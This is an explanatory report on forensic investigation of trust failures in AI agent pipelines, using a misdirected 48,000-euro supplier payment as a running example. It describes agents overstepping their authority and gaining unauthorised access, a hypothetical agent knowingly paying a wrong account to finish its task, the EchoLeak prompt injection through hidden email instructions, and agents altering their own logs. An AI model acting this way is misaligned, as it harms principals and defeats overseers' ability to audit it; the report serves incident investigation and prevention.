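# Investigating a failure of delegated trust in an AI agent pipeline

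## What it means to delegate trust to an AI component

An agent pipeline is a chain of AI models, ordinary software and tools in which each part acts on what earlier parts hand over. People use such pipelines to write software, compile research and buy things online. The parts act on behalf of a person or organisation called the *principal*. Sometimes a part uses its authority outside the limits its principal intended, for example by paying a stranger or deleting files that nobody asked it to touch. This is a *trust failure*, and an investigator has to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, cites recent cases at the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents went beyond their operating boundaries and gained unauthorised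 access to outside systems.

### The parts of a pipeline

Each agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. A model on its own can recommend a flight but cannot book one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two layers of software that let the model act. The harness runs a loop that turns the model's output into an action and the outcome of that action into input for the model's next step. The scaffold connects the model to particular tools and services. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses a simpler terminology, calling code that does both jobs *scaffolding*. The developer usually adds a system prompt, a standing instruction that goes to the model with every task.

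An agent acts through its tools, which may include a web browser, a place to run code or a bank account. Many tools require a credential, such as a password or an access key. A *grant* is any permission, credential or tool that someone gives a component so that it can act. An agent may call a tool with all the permissions of the user who started it, or under a separate identity with its own permissions, and Pustozerova and colleagues want incident reports to record which one it used. Most pipelines also contain checks, which may be fixed rules in ordinary code, models that judge another model's output, or sometimes a person who has to approve the action.

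Suppose a company uses a pipeline of AI agents to pay its suppliers. A reader agent goes through the company's email and extracts the payee, amount and account from each invoice. A payer agent, which has access to the company's bank account, uses these entries to propose payments. A checker model approves or rejects each payment before any money moves. One day 48,000 euros go to the wrong account. The payer agent ordered the transfer, the checker model approved it and the bank carried it out, all without a crash or an alarm.

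### Reliance, grant and limit

When the company divided up the job, it also handed over authority and responsibility. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), stresses that delegation involves both. *Delegated trust* is reliance on a component to use the authority it has been given within the limits its principal intended.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines trust as "accepted dependence". System A depends on system B to the extent that B's failures would affect A, and A trusts B when somebody has judged that dependence acceptable. The judgement may be stated in a contract, or it may be implicit, unthinking or even unwilling, where A has no alternative. The less A does to tolerate B's failures, the more A trusts B. By that measure, a payer agent that never compares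 account numbers with a list of known suppliers trusts the reader agent completely, regardless of what is written in the design documents.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes full delegation, which lets the agent do whatever the delegator may do, from scoped delegation, which covers only some actions or resources, and conditional delegation, which holds only in stated circumstances. The payer agent might have full authority over the bank account, or it might be allowed only to transfer money to suppliers, and only after the checker model has approved. An agent may also pass part of its authority on to another agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) represents these delegations as a graph and requires that authority stay contained along every link. American law has a similar rule for people. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006),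 an agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so, and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

A map of grants can still mislead, because the pipeline relies on every step in the chain, including steps that pass on no permission. The reader agent has no grant at the bank, yet the account number it writes down determines where the money goes.

The limit is the hardest part to establish, because principals rarely write it out in full. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, use the example of a principal who wants a document sent overnight and allows at most 100 dollars. An agent who spends 150 has exceeded its authority. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes nearly the same errand without a price limit, in which the assistant sends an urgent document with a courier who charges 150 dollars, although others charge 100 and 75. That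 choice was probably authorised, since a reasonable person with the same knowledge could have understood the instruction that way. An investigator therefore could not tell from a 150-dollar receipt alone whether the agent had exceeded its authority. More careful instructions would only partly solve this problem. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) treats incomplete instructions as inevitable and expects that AI agents, like human ones, will need to interpret them and use discretion.

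The legal test depends on what the agent reasonably believed the principal wanted, while the definition of a trust failure depends on what the principal actually intended. An agent that reasonably misreads an ambiguous instruction may therefore stay within its legal authority and still produce a trust failure. The definition is more convenient for an investigation because legal blame has little application to software. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* points out that software does not consent to the relationship and that the threat of liability does not restrain it. Whether the component had the means to know better is still important, but for establishing the cause of the failure rather than assigning blame.

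Agents often do bad work without any failure of trust. An agent that writes poor code within its remit has performed badly but has not exceeded its authority. The law treats these as breaches of separate duties, one to act with care and competence and another to act only within the authority given. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* makes the same distinction mathematically. It defines an agent's loss (how far its behaviour falls short) only within the authority granted, and counts anything outside that authority as a violation. When Anthropic let an AI agent run a small shop, the agent turned down good offers and sold goods at a loss. It did the job badly, but it was acting within its authority. Ezell and colleagues cite a case in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made changes nobody had intended and left the machine unusable, which is a trust failure.

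Some cases are hard to classify. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot told a customer that he could have a discount the airline did not offer, and a tribunal rejected the airline's claim that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. This could be a wrong answer to a question the chatbot was there to answer, or a promise it had no authority to make. The payment example is easier to classify. If the payer agent had paid the right supplier a week late, the company would have had a performance problem. Instead, the agent sent money to someone the company did not mean to pay, which is outside any sensible reading of the agent's remit.

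### Fault, error and failure

To trace how such a payment comes about, an investigator needs terms for the stages before the money leaves, and Avižienis and colleagues define three. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for a long time until an input activates it.

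Suppose, for illustration, that the wrong account number entered the pipeline at the reader agent. While the number is only in the reader's working state, it is an error that has not yet harmed anyone. The reader fails when it passes the number on. For the payer agent, that failure is an external fault, which causes a new error, a transfer order with the wrong destination. When the bank executes the order, the pipeline as a whole has failed. Whether the wrong number counts as an error, a failure or a fault therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary, so an investigator who reports that "the system failed" has to specify which system.

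An error doesn't always lead to a wrong payment. Something may overwrite it, no later step may use that part of the state, or a safeguard may catch it, which is what the checker model was for. A wrong payment therefore always raises the questions of where the error came from and why nothing stopped it.

Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by a system's function, or what people intend it to do, and not by the written specification alone. A pipeline can follow its specification exactly and still fail, in which case the fault was in the specification. They accept that people may dispute whether a failure occurred, or recognise it only after the damage. The same holds for trust failures, since the intended limit is often clearer after somebody has crossed it.

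### Four explanations

The 2004 taxonomy classifies faults from eight viewpoints and identifies 31 likely combinations out of a possible 256. Many of these concern hardware, but three distinctions matter most for an agent pipeline. The first is whether a fault is *internal* or *external* to the system. The second is whether it is *malicious*, meaning that someone introduced it to cause harm. The third is whether a non-malicious fault is *deliberate*. A deliberate one is a decision that turned out to be wrong, such as an operator's choice to break a procedure without seeing what damage might follow, while a non-deliberate one is a slip the person was unaware of.

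The first explanation is a *component bug*, a non-malicious fault inside a component that makes it depart from its specified behaviour on inputs it was meant to handle. This includes both mistakes and corners the developer knowingly cut to save money. *Adversarial action* is a malicious fault, a deliberate attempt by a person, or by a system under that person's direction, to make the pipeline act against its principal or against others. Most such faults come from outside, but the taxonomy also includes malicious logic that someone plants during development. An *unexpected input* is a non-malicious fault from outside: data, a task or a state of the environment that the designers did not foresee.

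*Knowing violation* is harder to derive because "Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" (Avižienis et al., 2004) treats only people, such as developers and operators, as able to break a rule deliberately. In an agent pipeline, a model often does what an operator used to do, reading the procedure and choosing the next step, so the question of deliberateness now applies to the component as well. A knowing violation is an action a model takes even though its records or tests show that it represented the action as against its principal's intent. This definition rests on evidence and doesn't assume that the model has a mind like a person's. The 2004 paper does list "emergent properties" like those of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, among the challenges expected to arrive unannounced.

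| Explanation | In the terms of 2004 | How 48,000 euros might go astray |
|---|---|---|
| Component bug | Internal, not malicious | The reader agent copies the wrong line from an ordinary invoice |
| Adversarial action | Malicious, usually external | A fraudster emails a forged invoice |
| Unexpected input | External, not malicious | A supplier's genuine email lists accounts for two firms after a merger, and the designers had assumed one |
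| Knowing violation | Deliberate on the part of the component | The payer agent's written reasoning notes that the account is not the supplier's, and the agent pays anyway to finish the task |

One could object that the last row is only a special case of the first. Somebody trained the model, the training left it with a tendency to override its principal, and in the vocabulary of 2004 that is an internal development fault like any other. As classification this seems right. The reason to keep the two apart is practical: a developer can correct a misread line by repairing the extraction step, whereas a model that recognised the limit and crossed it may well cross the next one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reasons in a similar way. It separates misuse by people from misalignment of the AI system according to which actor has bad intent, because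 the remedies for bad human actors and bad AI actors differ so much. (A knowing violation is a slightly wider notion than misalignment in that sense, since it requires no bad intent, only that the model represented the limit and acted against it.)

### What set it off and what let it through

None of the four explanations in the table is enough on its own to lose the money. For example, a forged invoice does no harm if the payer agent can transfer money only to accounts the company has already confirmed. Avižienis and colleagues define a *vulnerability* as an internal fault that lets an external fault do damage, and they hold that an external fault cannot cause an error without a vulnerability. The idea extends to trouble that starts inside the pipeline. The *initiating cause* is what started the trust failure, and it will be one of the four explanations or a mixture of them. An *enabling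 condition* is a standing weakness that let the initiating cause do harm.

Ezell and colleagues draw a loosely related distinction between system factors, which predispose an agent to incidents, and contextual factors, which precipitate them. They list excessive access to tools as contextual, although it is as much a standing weakness as a flaw in the code. They concede that the categories blur and advise choosing whichever points to a remedy. Asking what each factor contributed separates initiating causes from enabling conditions better than asking when it arose, because a bug may lie dormant for months. Without the initiating cause, the component would have stayed within its limits that day. If only the enabling condition had been absent, the component would still have gone wrong, but less money, or none, would have been lost.

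An investigation that finds only the fault, or only the conditions that let it cause a loss, leaves the company exposed. If engineers repair only the reader agent, the next forged invoice can still reach the same unguarded account by the same route. If they only cap the size of payments, the reader will keep misreading invoices and the company will lose money in smaller sums. Which repair matters more depends on why the failure happened. After an attack, the company cannot change the fraudster, so the enabling conditions are most of what it can change. It often does this by limiting each grant to what the task needs, which security engineers call least privilege. After a knowing violation by the model, the company can also tighten grants, but it would be rash to leave the model unchanged. Relying on correcting payments afterwards is also risky. Tomašev and colleagues count financial trades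 among the irreversible tasks that call for stricter limits on liability and authority.

The explanations can combine. Avižienis and colleagues observed long before AI agents that system failures often involve several coexisting faults. One example is EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data. The route was adversarial, and the lack of an effective filter in the scaffolding was an enabling condition. The model's own contribution is less clear. Ezell and colleagues write that it may have failed to tell the hidden commands from a user's request, or may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway, and that there isn't enough public information to determine which. If the model did identify them, the attack may have led to a knowing violation.

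Incidents in which every part works are harder still. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that harm can arise from the way models in a pipeline interact, even when each performs as expected. Developers seem to have encountered this too. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) surveyed 145 developers about a catalogue of faults, symptoms and root causes. Of these, 83.8% reported that it covered the faults they had encountered, and respondents named coordination between several agents as one of the gaps. In the payment pipeline, the reader agent might correctly report the account number on an invoice, the payer agent might pay the account it received, and the checker model might confirm that the two numbers match, all without any of them having been assigned to find out whose account it was.

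## Reconstructing what happened from the records

A forged invoice, a misread line, or a model that deliberately paid the wrong account could each leave the same entry on the company's bank statement. To tell them apart, an investigator first needs to establish what each component received, what it did next, and on whose authority. Some of the most useful records of these events last only seconds.

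### Preserving the evidence and containing the component

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence in an AI system by how fast it disappears. It adapts RFC 3227, an internet guideline that advises investigators to collect the most short-lived evidence first. The working memory of the chips that run the model ranks first, and the next request may overwrite it. It is followed by the context window (all the text the model had available when it chose an action), messages travelling to and from tools, and the memory of the computer that runs the agent's software. Logs are fifth, above the document stores an agent searches, its saved traces and notes, the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and the training data.

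By the time somebody notices a missing payment, the three shortest-lived kinds of evidence have usually gone, unless software was already saving them. The model's developer holds the durable evidence, and the company that lost the money usually cannot get it. The company should therefore first copy what it can reach and may soon lose, such as server memory, logs and the agent's notes, and write to the developer early to ask for the rest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun offer their procedure as a starting point, and nobody has yet evaluated it across a set of real investigations.

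Default settings can shorten the time investigators have to collect logs. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, by comparing disk images taken before and after each action. OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours each time it starts, so an administrator who responds to an incident by restarting it may destroy the logs that would have explained the incident. Conversations survive better because deleting one only renames its file and removes it from an index.

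It is therefore safer to contain a component from outside. In the payment example, the company can ask the bank to suspend the payer agent's credential, which stops further transfers without changing the agent's memory or files. If money is still leaving, the company should do this before copying anything. It can then pause the machine and copy its memory and disk before anyone restarts, patches or deletes anything. Leaving the agent running after the suspension would be a mistake, because its transfers would be refused and it would add new entries to its notes and perhaps look for another way to finish the task.

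### Three classes of information

Ezell and colleagues sort the useful records into three classes. For each class, they separate what an incident report should include from what developers and deployers should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| Class | Causal questions it helps to answer | Report | Retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | What did each component receive and produce? Was the input ordinary, malicious or unforeseen? Did the model's reasoning mention the limit? | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of every component, with times and identifiers |
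| System documentation and access | Did training, the system prompt or a recent change introduce the fault? Does the failure recur? | Links to public documentation, exact model and system version, settings that are not sensitive | Design and training documents, change logs, and a secure way to give investigators access |
| Tool information | What could the agent reach? Did the tool work? | The tool's identity, version, functions and access requirements | Actions attempted, data returned, how the agent gained access, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

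Activity logs are the most direct evidence for the four explanations. The log of a single agent run is its *transcript*, which contains the inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and results. If the transcript shows that the reader agent received an ordinary invoice and wrote down the wrong account, the likely cause is a component bug. A forged invoice, or an email listing two accounts after a merger, would appear in the input. The reasoning may show whether the payer agent had judged the account to be wrong, but written reasoning does not always reflect why a model acted, and it may be incomplete. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw can store only what the model's provider sends, which for some leading models is a summary and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning.

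The other two classes explain why a component could fail. A change log can show that an engineer rewrote the system prompt the day before, and tool information can show that the payer agent had access to accounts it never needed. Ezell and colleagues write that an investigator of EchoLeak, the weakness in Microsoft's Copilot, would still need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning trace and the change log for Microsoft's defences. Of these, the reasoning trace is the most likely to show whether the model recognised the commands hidden in the email.

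The division between reporting and retaining protects users' data and developers' trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues add a security reason: an attacker might target a system with a duty to report simply to get confidential information into the report. They also want more detail than Ezell and colleagues in some areas, including every read and write to the agent's memory, the chain of delegation and the messages between agents. They separate what an agent could do by design from what it did during the incident.

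A long log can still omit the decisive step. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) describes a case in which a poisoned file had entered a knowledge base of hundreds of documents. The log held the user's task, the research plan, links to web pages and requests to the model provider, but not the individual function calls. The analyst therefore could not tell which call had brought in the malicious content and had to inspect the candidates by hand. Logs can also be too low-level to interpret easily. Pustozerova and colleagues give the example of a logged click on a region of a web page, which means little until someone establishes that the region was the "approve" button.

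### One timeline, and an identity for each action

The reader agent, the payer agent and the bank may run on different computers, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn of delays and inconsistent clocks between them. The investigator can measure the difference between two clocks from an exchange that appears in both logs. Suppose the payer agent's log shows the transfer request leaving at 10:02:11 and the reply arriving at 10:02:14, while the bank's log shows the request arriving at 10:03:42 and the reply leaving at 10:03:43. The request cannot arrive before it leaves, so the bank's clock is at most 91 seconds ahead. The reply cannot arrive before the bank sends it, so the bank's clock is at least 89 seconds ahead. The investigator can subtract 90 seconds from the bank's times, but the result may be off by a second either way, so the investigator should not state an order for events closer together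 than that. The investigator should keep the original times beside the corrected ones, and repeat the measurement if the records cover days, because clocks drift.

Once the times are aligned, an investigator can use identifiers to connect the records. In OpenClaw, a session is a continuing conversation, and each run handles one interaction within it. Each tool call has its own identifier, which appears again with the result. Log entries for tool calls include the run and tool-call identifiers, so an investigator can match them to the transcript exactly. Other entries, such as the list of tools available at the start of a run, have no session identifier. Gruber and Hilgert match these by closeness in time, which is weaker evidence of a connection, and the timeline should mark these matches as weaker.

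When OpenClaw's main agent starts a subagent, a temporary helper for part of a task, the subagent's transcript labels the main agent's instructions as coming from a user. Someone who read only that transcript could blame a person for instructions that an agent wrote. The main agent's transcript includes the subagent's session identifier, so an investigator can trace the instructions back to the main agent.

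The bank's log records only keys and logins, not which agent used them. The company therefore needs its own record of the identity behind each tool call. Pustozerova and colleagues note that this record helps distinguish poor identity management from a bypass of the access controls. Suppose a transfer exceeds the payer agent's own limit. If the agent was using an accountant's permissions, the limit never applied, and the company had set up its identities badly. If the agent was using its own identity, the limit should have stopped the transfer, and the investigator has to find out why it didn't.

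A shared credential removes this distinction. If the payer agent, a nightly script and two accountants all use one key, the bank's log shows only that a transfer came from one of those four or from someone who had stolen the key. The time and network address may make one of them more likely, but the script and the agent may well run on the same machine. Replacing the key after the incident prevents further misuse but doesn't reveal who used it before. Separate keys help only if they were in place before the incident, with a record of which component held each one. That record can store a fingerprint of each key instead of the key itself, so that a leaked record doesn't give access to the bank account.

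Even perfect attribution may not explain a failure. The chain of delegation identifies who started a task, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the problem may have come from the data an agent received, a malicious tool, faulty communication between agents or the way somebody deployed them.

### Records that someone could have altered

This reconstruction assumes that the records are genuine. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an agent may manipulate logs to hide malicious activity if someone has programmed or compromised it to do so. If an agent has write access to its own log, that log is weaker evidence, even if the agent never used the access.

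A common safeguard is an append-only log, to which software can add entries but in which it cannot change old ones. Hash-chaining makes a breach of that rule detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if any character of the data changes. In the scheme that *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the hash of each entry covers both the entry and the hash before it:

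*h*ₙ = H(*entry*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

The first entry uses a fixed starting value. If somebody edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the later hashes that depend on it. A verifier recomputes the chain from the beginning and gives the position of the first mismatch. Maintaining the chain takes little time or storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a median delay of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage per event for one such log.

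Someone with full control of the log can defeat the chain by rewriting every entry and recalculating every hash. Cutting off the last few entries also leaves a chain that passes the check. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents' tool use from a separate machine, lets operators guard against a full rewrite by copying the latest hash to outside storage that nobody can overwrite. Any later version of the log has to agree with that copy. The copy matters most when the investigator comes from outside the company, because existing monitoring platforms are designed on the assumption that the operator will cooperate, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) observes.

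A hash cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or reveal an event that the software never recorded. The investigator needs a record kept where the agent could not write, and the services it called are the obvious source. Gruber and Hilgert compare records within a single installation, and treat a tool call that appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript as a possible sign of tampering. A bank's log is a stronger check because the company does not control it.

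Suppose the transcript and the bank's log disagree about the missing 48,000 euros. According to the transcript, the payer agent called the transfer tool with the supplier's account, which ends in 4417, and received the reply "accepted". The bank's log has an order for 48,000 euros to an account ending in 9023, with the same tool-call identifier and a corrected time within a second of the call. An investigator with only the transcript would suspect the bank, and one with only the bank's log would conclude that the agent had chosen the wrong account.

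Three explanations fit both records. Someone may have edited the transcript, the bank's log may be wrong, or the connector (the code that turns the agent's tool call into a bank order) may have changed the account number. If the transcript's chain matches a hash that the company stored elsewhere minutes after the payment, nobody edited the entry after that. If the receiving bank confirms that the money arrived at 9023, the first bank's log is right about the destination. That leaves the connector. Even if it keeps no log, the investigator can run its saved version on the same call, with the live bank disconnected. If it looks up suppliers in an outdated address book and produces 9023, the company has probably found a component bug in ordinary software, and the model had named the right account.

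### Observed, inferred and missing

Before that last test, the investigator knew less than a reader would assume from a fluent account of the incident. Marking each finding with its status shows readers how much the investigator knew.

| Finding | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded tool call named the account ending in 4417 | Observed | Transcript |
| The bank received an order for the account ending in 9023 | Observed | Bank log |
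| Both entries concern the same transfer | Inferred | Same identifier and amount, matching corrected time |
| The connector changed the account number | Inferred | The alternatives do not fit the other records |
| The order as it left the connector | Missing | The connector keeps no log |

When an investigator correctly guesses which record an agent relied on, the guess is easily mistaken for a finding. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on records of agents working in a simulated bank. Before each action, an agent had to list the inputs it relied on, using short labels such as "in-3". Two language models then acted as investigators. One of their tasks was to identify which earlier record the agent had cited, among those containing a given value such as an account number. In 28 of the 64 cases, this was impossible without a table linking labels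 to records, and the right answer was that the evidence was insufficient.

Without the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still named a source in 26 of those 28 cases. Of those answers, 22 agreed with the complete records, so a test that scored only accuracy would have counted them as correct. The other model, GPT-5.6 Luna, made 21 unsupported assertions, 12 of which agreed with the complete records. With the table, Sonnet gave a supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. Checking one model's answer against the other's was unreliable, because in 11 of the 64 cases both gave the same unsupported answer, which happened to be right. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made no mistakes in any condition and declined to answer where it should.

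The study used one simulated bank and no human investigators, so its error rates may not carry over to real cases. Even so, its practical lesson seems sound, which is to keep the table that links labels to records and to use ordinary code for any check that consists of matching. Yun and colleagues also distinguish between a list of sources that the agent left empty, a list it never produced, and a list that nobody gave the investigator, which an investigator could easily confuse. Similarly, if the principal's original request is missing, an email that quotes it does not establish what the principal asked for.

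### What replay needs

Investigators can narrow some gaps by *replay*, which means running the component again from a saved state, either unchanged or with one factor altered. The connector was easy to replay because ordinary software usually produces the same output from the same input and data. Replaying a model is harder. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating why a model took a harmful action, lists the minimum needed as the transcript of the message history and snapshots of the file system.

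Investigators also need the exact model version, because the same product name may refer to a different model a month later. They need the settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the random seed where the provider offers one. They also need the complete context: the system prompt, the agent's memory and any documents it had retrieved. OpenClaw does not save the assembled context. Gruber and Hilgert could rebuild earlier versions of some files from the agent's reads and edits in the transcript, but this method misses any change a person made directly.

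In a long run, the harness may replace older text with a summary as the conversation approaches the limit of the context window. This step, called compaction, can drop an account number or a restriction from the principal. A replay from the full conversation would then give the model information it no longer had at that point in the original run. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes recording which identifiers and constraints survived each compaction, together with a hash of the full transcript and a pointer to it.

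A replay may differ from the original run even when everything was saved. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every variable under their control and could not make OpenClaw behave identically across runs. The same request for a reminder sometimes produced a scheduled job and sometimes an edit to a file of periodic tasks, depending on the context the model received. They attribute the variation to random sampling, small differences in how the software assembles the context, and changing replies from outside services. A single replay in which the failure does not recur therefore proves little. Even with 20 independent replays, a failure that occurs in one run out of ten has about a 12% chance of never appearing. Investigators can also use replay to test causes by changing one factor and comparing the results, but they need a faithful baseline first.

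Live external services often make it hard to replay a run. Calling the bank again could resend the 48,000 euros, and the account balance has changed since the original run. The investigator can play back the bank's recorded replies as long as the agent repeats its original calls, but a new call has no recorded reply. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests using a language model to simulate the results of tool calls. This keeps the replay going, but the agent may react to a mistake in the simulation.

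Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the model itself may also be gone, because a provider may silently update or retire it between the incident and the investigation. They propose model version attestation, a verifiable and timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration, document store and serving conditions behind it. They read the EU AI Act as pointing towards such a mechanism without defining one. Until one exists, an outside investigator who queries the model months later has to assume that it has not changed, and usually cannot check.

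### How long the records last

An investigation can fail because the records it needs were deleted before it began. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company automatically deletes the inputs and outputs of customers who use its models through the API (the interface for other software) within 30 days, unless the customer controls storage for the service, a separate agreement applies, or Anthropic needs the data to enforce its usage policy or meet legal requirements. A supplier with 60-day payment terms might not complain about an unpaid invoice until well after the records have been deleted.

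Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which Anthropic stores no inputs or outputs except to comply with the law or combat misuse. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it might be able to confirm that a classifier flagged something but not supply the text that triggered the flag. Anthropic has stricter terms for its most capable models. Its *API and data retention* lists Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 and several earlier versions as requiring 30-day retention, with zero retention available only by express authorisation. Anthropic states that when a customer uses these models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained data stays in that cloud, so a request to preserve evidence has to go to the company that holds the data.

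These terms are changing. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic was backing away from the 30-day rule after business customers objected that it made the models hard to use with sensitive information. A new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, is eventually meant to give them the privacy of zero retention. If a company relies on its provider for evidence, its own privacy settings may have removed that evidence.

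The EU AI Act sets a longer minimum for high-risk systems, which must log events throughout their lifetime and keep the logs for at least six months. Amendments have deferred the high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028. Pustozerova and colleagues find that the Act does not specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation, and that the six-month minimum may expire before anyone recognises a gradual attack.

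Keeping every record for years would preserve evidence, but there are serious objections to it. The reader agent goes through the company's whole inbox, so its transcripts contain job applications, medical notes and the bank details of people who have nothing to do with any incident. A large archive of this material is worth stealing, and keeping it conflicts with data minimisation, the principle in European privacy law that an organisation should hold no more personal data than its purpose requires. Pustozerova and colleagues regard the balance between evidential value and data protection as an open research problem.

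As a compromise, Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, extending it when an incident needs investigation, and starting with a longer period where an agent handles money or has access to users' accounts. *aiAuthZ* computes its chain from fingerprints of the content and from the decisions taken, so an operator can erase the encrypted content after the retention period and still verify the log. The company could then prove years later that the payer agent had requested a transfer and that the system had allowed it, but without the invoice it could not tell a forgery from a misread line. If an agent pays suppliers, the company should therefore keep the full content for at least as long as a supplier might take to notice a missing payment.

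## What counts as the cause of a failure

A complete timeline of the missing payment may list forty events, most of them harmless. Investigators usually pick out the ones that mattered with what lawyers call the *but-for test*, which counts an event as a cause of the loss if the loss would not have occurred without it. Suppose the reader agent copied the wrong account number from an ordinary invoice. If the money would have reached the supplier had the agent copied the right number, the copying error passes the test.

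Investigators of an agent pipeline can sometimes find out what would have happened if one step had been different, by restoring a saved state, changing that step and letting the run continue. After a plane crash, they can only reason about it. The but-for test, under which a step is a cause if the failure would not have happened without it, still gives the wrong answer in some cases, and a fraudster can easily create such a case.

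### Two forged documents

Suppose a fraudster sends the company a forged invoice and a forged letter announcing that the supplier has changed banks. Both documents give the same wrong account, and the pipeline sends the payment there. Either document alone would have been enough to misdirect the payment, so neither passes the but-for test, although the company would have paid the right account if it had received neither.

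The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a theory of *actual causation*, which concerns the causes of one particular event, partly to deal with such cases. They describe the situation with variables and equations. Let *I* be 1 if the forged invoice arrives, *L* be 1 if the forged letter arrives, and *M* be 1 if the money goes to the wrong account:

*M* = max(*I*, *L*)

All three variables actually had the value 1. Halpern and Pearl let the investigator test one variable under a contingency, which means holding some of the others at chosen values. In their 2005 definition, those values may differ from the actual ones. With *L* held at 0, changing *I* from 1 to 0 changes *M* from 1 to 0, so the invoice is a cause. By the same reasoning, with *I* held at 0, the letter is also a cause. The definition also requires that the suspected cause still produce the outcome when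 the investigator restores it under the contingency. Without this condition, investigators could choose contingencies that would make almost anything a cause. The invoice meets the condition, because *I* = 1 and *L* = 0 give *M* = 1.

Halpern's 2015 revision allows the investigator to hold other variables only at the values they actually had. *L* then has to stay at 1, so changing *I* alone does not change the outcome. Changing both does, so the cause is the pair of documents, and each document is part of it. Under either version, if removing a suspicious input makes no difference in a replay, the investigator should remove it again together with the other suspicious inputs before ruling it out.

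The theory also covers a forgery that served only as a backup. Suppose the reader agent opened the invoice first, found an account number and stopped without reading the letter. Without the invoice, the agent would have read the letter, so the invoice again fails the but-for test. But if the investigator holds fixed that the agent never read the letter, removing the invoice prevents the fraudulent payment. The invoice is therefore a cause and the letter is not. The investigator can tell which case applies by checking the transcript to see which documents the agent opened.

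The answer depends on which variables the investigator includes. Let *C* be 1 if someone telephones the supplier to confirm any new account. The equation becomes:

*M* = max(*I*, *L*) × (1 − *C*)

Nobody telephoned, so *C* was 0. Setting *C* to 1 would have saved the payment regardless of the documents. The missing call therefore passes the simple but-for test, which both forgeries fail. An investigator who left it out of the model would have missed an enabling condition.

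### Two definitions of the decisive step

Researchers who study failing agents usually look for a single step at which the run went wrong. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, calls this step the *decisive error*. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it as the earliest step where correcting the action, and letting the rest of the run unfold from there, would make the task succeed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the earliest step after which every feasible continuation of the run would have failed.

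These definitions can name different steps in the same run:

1. The reader agent opens an ordinary invoice.
2. The reader agent copies the wrong account number.
3. The payer agent drafts a payment to that account.
4. The payer agent submits the draft for approval.
5. The checker model, which has instructions to compare the account with the company's list of suppliers, approves the draft.
6. Ordinary software sends the approved order to the bank.

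Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error is step 2. Rejecting the draft at step 5 would also have kept the money from being misdirected, but step 2 came earlier. Under the definition in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, the decisive step is step 5, because it was the checker model's last chance to catch the error before the software automatically sent the order. Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later fails to detect it. They attribute the failure to the verifier.

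The company needs to know about both steps, because step 2 was the initiating cause and step 5 was where a safeguard failed. If the pipeline had no checker model and nothing else could have caught the error, step 2 would be the decisive step under both definitions. Adding a checker can therefore move the decisive step away from the reader agent even if that agent's performance stays the same. A company that counted faults by decisive step might conclude that its checker was the weakest component and overlook the reader agent, which kept supplying wrong numbers.

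The word "inevitable" is also hard to apply to language models, because their output is partly random. A later agent nearly always has some small chance of noticing the mistake, so failure is seldom literally inevitable until the last irreversible action. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by asking whether a later component was explicitly responsible for catching the error. The answer depends partly on how the designers assigned duties, and people can disagree about it. When three experienced annotators labelled failures independently, their agreement was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

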